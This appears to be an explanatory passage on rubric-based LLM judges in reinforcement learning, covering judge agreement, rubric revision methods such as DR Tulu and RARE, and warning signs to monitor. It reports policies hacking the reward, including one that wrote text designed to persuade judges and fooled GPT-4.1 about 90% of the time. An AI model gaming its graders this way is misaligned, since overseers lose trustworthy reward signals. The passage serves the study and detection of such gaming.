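Judges can agree on a score that is wrong, although designers often take agreement as evidence that scores are right. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, asked Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to grade answers from 32 models to 100 writing tasks. One answer, an investment pitch for a Chinese education company, projected rapid growth from tutoring schoolchildren, although China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Claude gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9, with praise for its professional tone and confident figures. When the judges had to write down relevant knowledge before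 grading, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation on individual answers was 0.72. Even the lower figure was calculated across answers to different prompts, so it doesn't measure agreement within a GRPO group, where all the answers are to the same prompt.

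Song and colleagues then tested how much of the agreement came from sharing a rubric. When each judge wrote its own criteria, the average correlation was 0.24. When all three used the same five headings, such as content and style, but wrote their own standards under each, the correlation rose to 0.62. They conclude that the shared structure accounts for 62% of the agreement, because the increase of 0.38 is roughly that share of 0.62.

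This doesn't prove that the judges relied on superficial cues. Judges with different criteria grade different things, so their scores would likely diverge anyway. The study also has no human scores to show which grades were right. The tutoring example is stronger evidence because the flaw is a matter of fact.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judges with human raters and finds another kind of shared error. On scoring levels that depended on knowledge missing from the rubric, such as how learners of English usually write, every language-model judge departed from the raters in the same direction. Adding the raters' conventions to the rubric might help, but the study can't separate the effect of the missing knowledge from other possible causes, such as a shared reluctance to give top marks.

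A policy can learn to exploit a weakness that several judges share. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the standard of quality and trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then used the judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

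All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually hacked the reward. Most reached the maximum score from their training judge while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a trained 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each prompt raised its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 0.88 to 0.90 (Krippendorff's alpha), slightly above the best reasoning judge's 0.89. Policies trained with the rubrics still hacked the reward, so agreement on a fixed set of answers did not predict whether the judge would prevent hacking in training.

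Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with GPT-OSS-120B too. But when the researchers read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy, they found that it produced text designed to persuade the judge instead of giving useful answers. The same tactic worked on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, where GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to the baseline's about 90% of the time. Changing the judge's instructions to rule out the tactic didn't stop it from working on GPT-OSS-120B.

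The reasoning judges may have acquired GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses by training on its reasoning, which would explain why GPT-OSS-120B failed as an apparently independent check. It gave lower scores to policies produced by reasoning judges trained without its reasoning. One sign of the failure was that GPT-OSS-120B's scores jumped suddenly after 700 to 1,000 steps of slow improvement.

### Revising the rubric during training

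The main response to these failures is to revise the rubric as the policy changes. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) did this while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports from web searches.

1. Before training, a language model writes criteria for each question from the results of a web search. These stay in use throughout.
2. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's current answers, the material its searches found, and the existing criteria. It adds criteria for strengths that the rubric misses and for common faults, such as copying sources word for word.
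3. A judge scores the answers against the criteria.
4. A program removes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, then keeps a limited number with the highest standard deviations.

Models trained with the revised rubrics scored up to two points higher than those trained with the initial criteria alone, and the gap widened during training.

If the judge is noisy, the fourth step can favour a vague criterion over a useful one. When a vague yes/no criterion gets random verdicts, their variance over eight answers averages 0.22. A criterion that reliably picks out one good answer in eight has a variance of only 0.11, so the rule would usually keep the vague one. Regrading some of the answers to estimate the judge noise, then subtracting it from each criterion's variance, would correct the ranking.

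*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes smaller changes. It replaces only the criteria on which every current answer earns full marks. A model writes each replacement to capture a remaining difference between the answers, and the judge rescores them before the update. The table shows the results of training Qwen3-4B to write video scripts, averaged over four runs for each reward.

| Reward | Script quality, out of 100 |
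|---|---|
| No training | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 72.0 |
| Fixed rubric for each type of video | 72.8 |
| *DR Tulu*'s method, adapted to scripts | 70.4 |
| *RARE*, new criteria for desired qualities | 74.0 |
| *RARE*, new criteria for observed flaws | 75.8 |

Revising a rubric can lower scores, as it did for the adapted *DR Tulu* method, which scored below both fixed rubrics. Tian and colleagues warn that revision can discard criteria that still distinguish between answers. Fixed rubrics for single prompts also did no better than those shared across a type of video. GPT-5.4 both wrote the rubrics and graded the final scripts, so its biases may have contributed to the gains. However, people who compared scripts blind also favoured the version that targeted flaws.

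Another approach is to test new criteria against answers a program can check. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards the rubric writer when meeting its criteria correlates with a correct final answer. This requires known answers, which many open-ended tasks lack.

Revising a rubric during training changes what the reward measures. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* gives the example of a geometry problem whose rubric, at step 50, mostly checked the outcome. By step 350 it checked for particular intermediate equations, and by step 700 it also covered the geometric justification and the presentation. A score of 0.7 therefore measures different things at steps 50 and 700, and the reward curve can't show how much the policy has improved. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better results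 on their benchmarks.

Removing a saturated criterion also removes the reward for meeting it. If all eight bicarbonate answers warn against correcting the acidity too fast, *RARE* may replace that criterion, and the policy can then drop the warning without losing reward. In the script experiments, the policies still met most of the earlier requirements, but a safety requirement should stay in the rubric permanently. *EvoRubric* keeps its base rubric and its judge fixed for the whole run, and *MetaRubric* clarifies ambiguous criteria without changing their core meaning.

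*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a simpler method, which leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step. This makes it harder for the policy to score well with a fixed template. The judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the omissions don't favour one answer over another. However, averaging over fewer criteria removes less of the judge's noise.

### What to monitor

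Monitoring needs a measure that stays the same while the policy and the training rubric change. A designer can set aside some prompts, have the policy answer them at regular intervals, and grade the answers each time with the same rubric and graders.

| Measure | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an independent grader | Stalls or falls while the training reward rises | The policy is exploiting the judge or the rubric |
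| Answer length | Grows without a gain from the independent grader | The judge favours length, or the rubric rewards inclusion |
| Pass rate for each criterion | Approaches 100% | Saturation, or answers that meet the criterion only on the surface |
| SNR on the current policy's answers | Falls, or rises because of one criterion | Similar answers or a noisier judge if it falls; possibly a bias if it rises |

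As in the experiment proposed earlier, the independent grader should come from another model family and do some of its grading without the rubric. It also has to keep grading throughout training. When GPT-4o mini was the judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the training judge's score did not indicate that training should stop.

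That study also describes a check that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four runs, the check located the peak in the stronger judges' score to within 100 steps. It can't expose a faulty rubric, because the rubric defines the behaviour the check measures.

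Experts need to check a sample of the verdicts behind pass rates, because they can tell real improvement from surface compliance. After revising a rubric, grading the same answers with the old and new versions shows how much of the change in SNR comes from the rubric and how much from the policy.

People should also read some of the highest-scoring answers at each check, and more of them after any sudden improvement. Liu and colleagues found the hacking this way, after both judges and a public benchmark had missed it.
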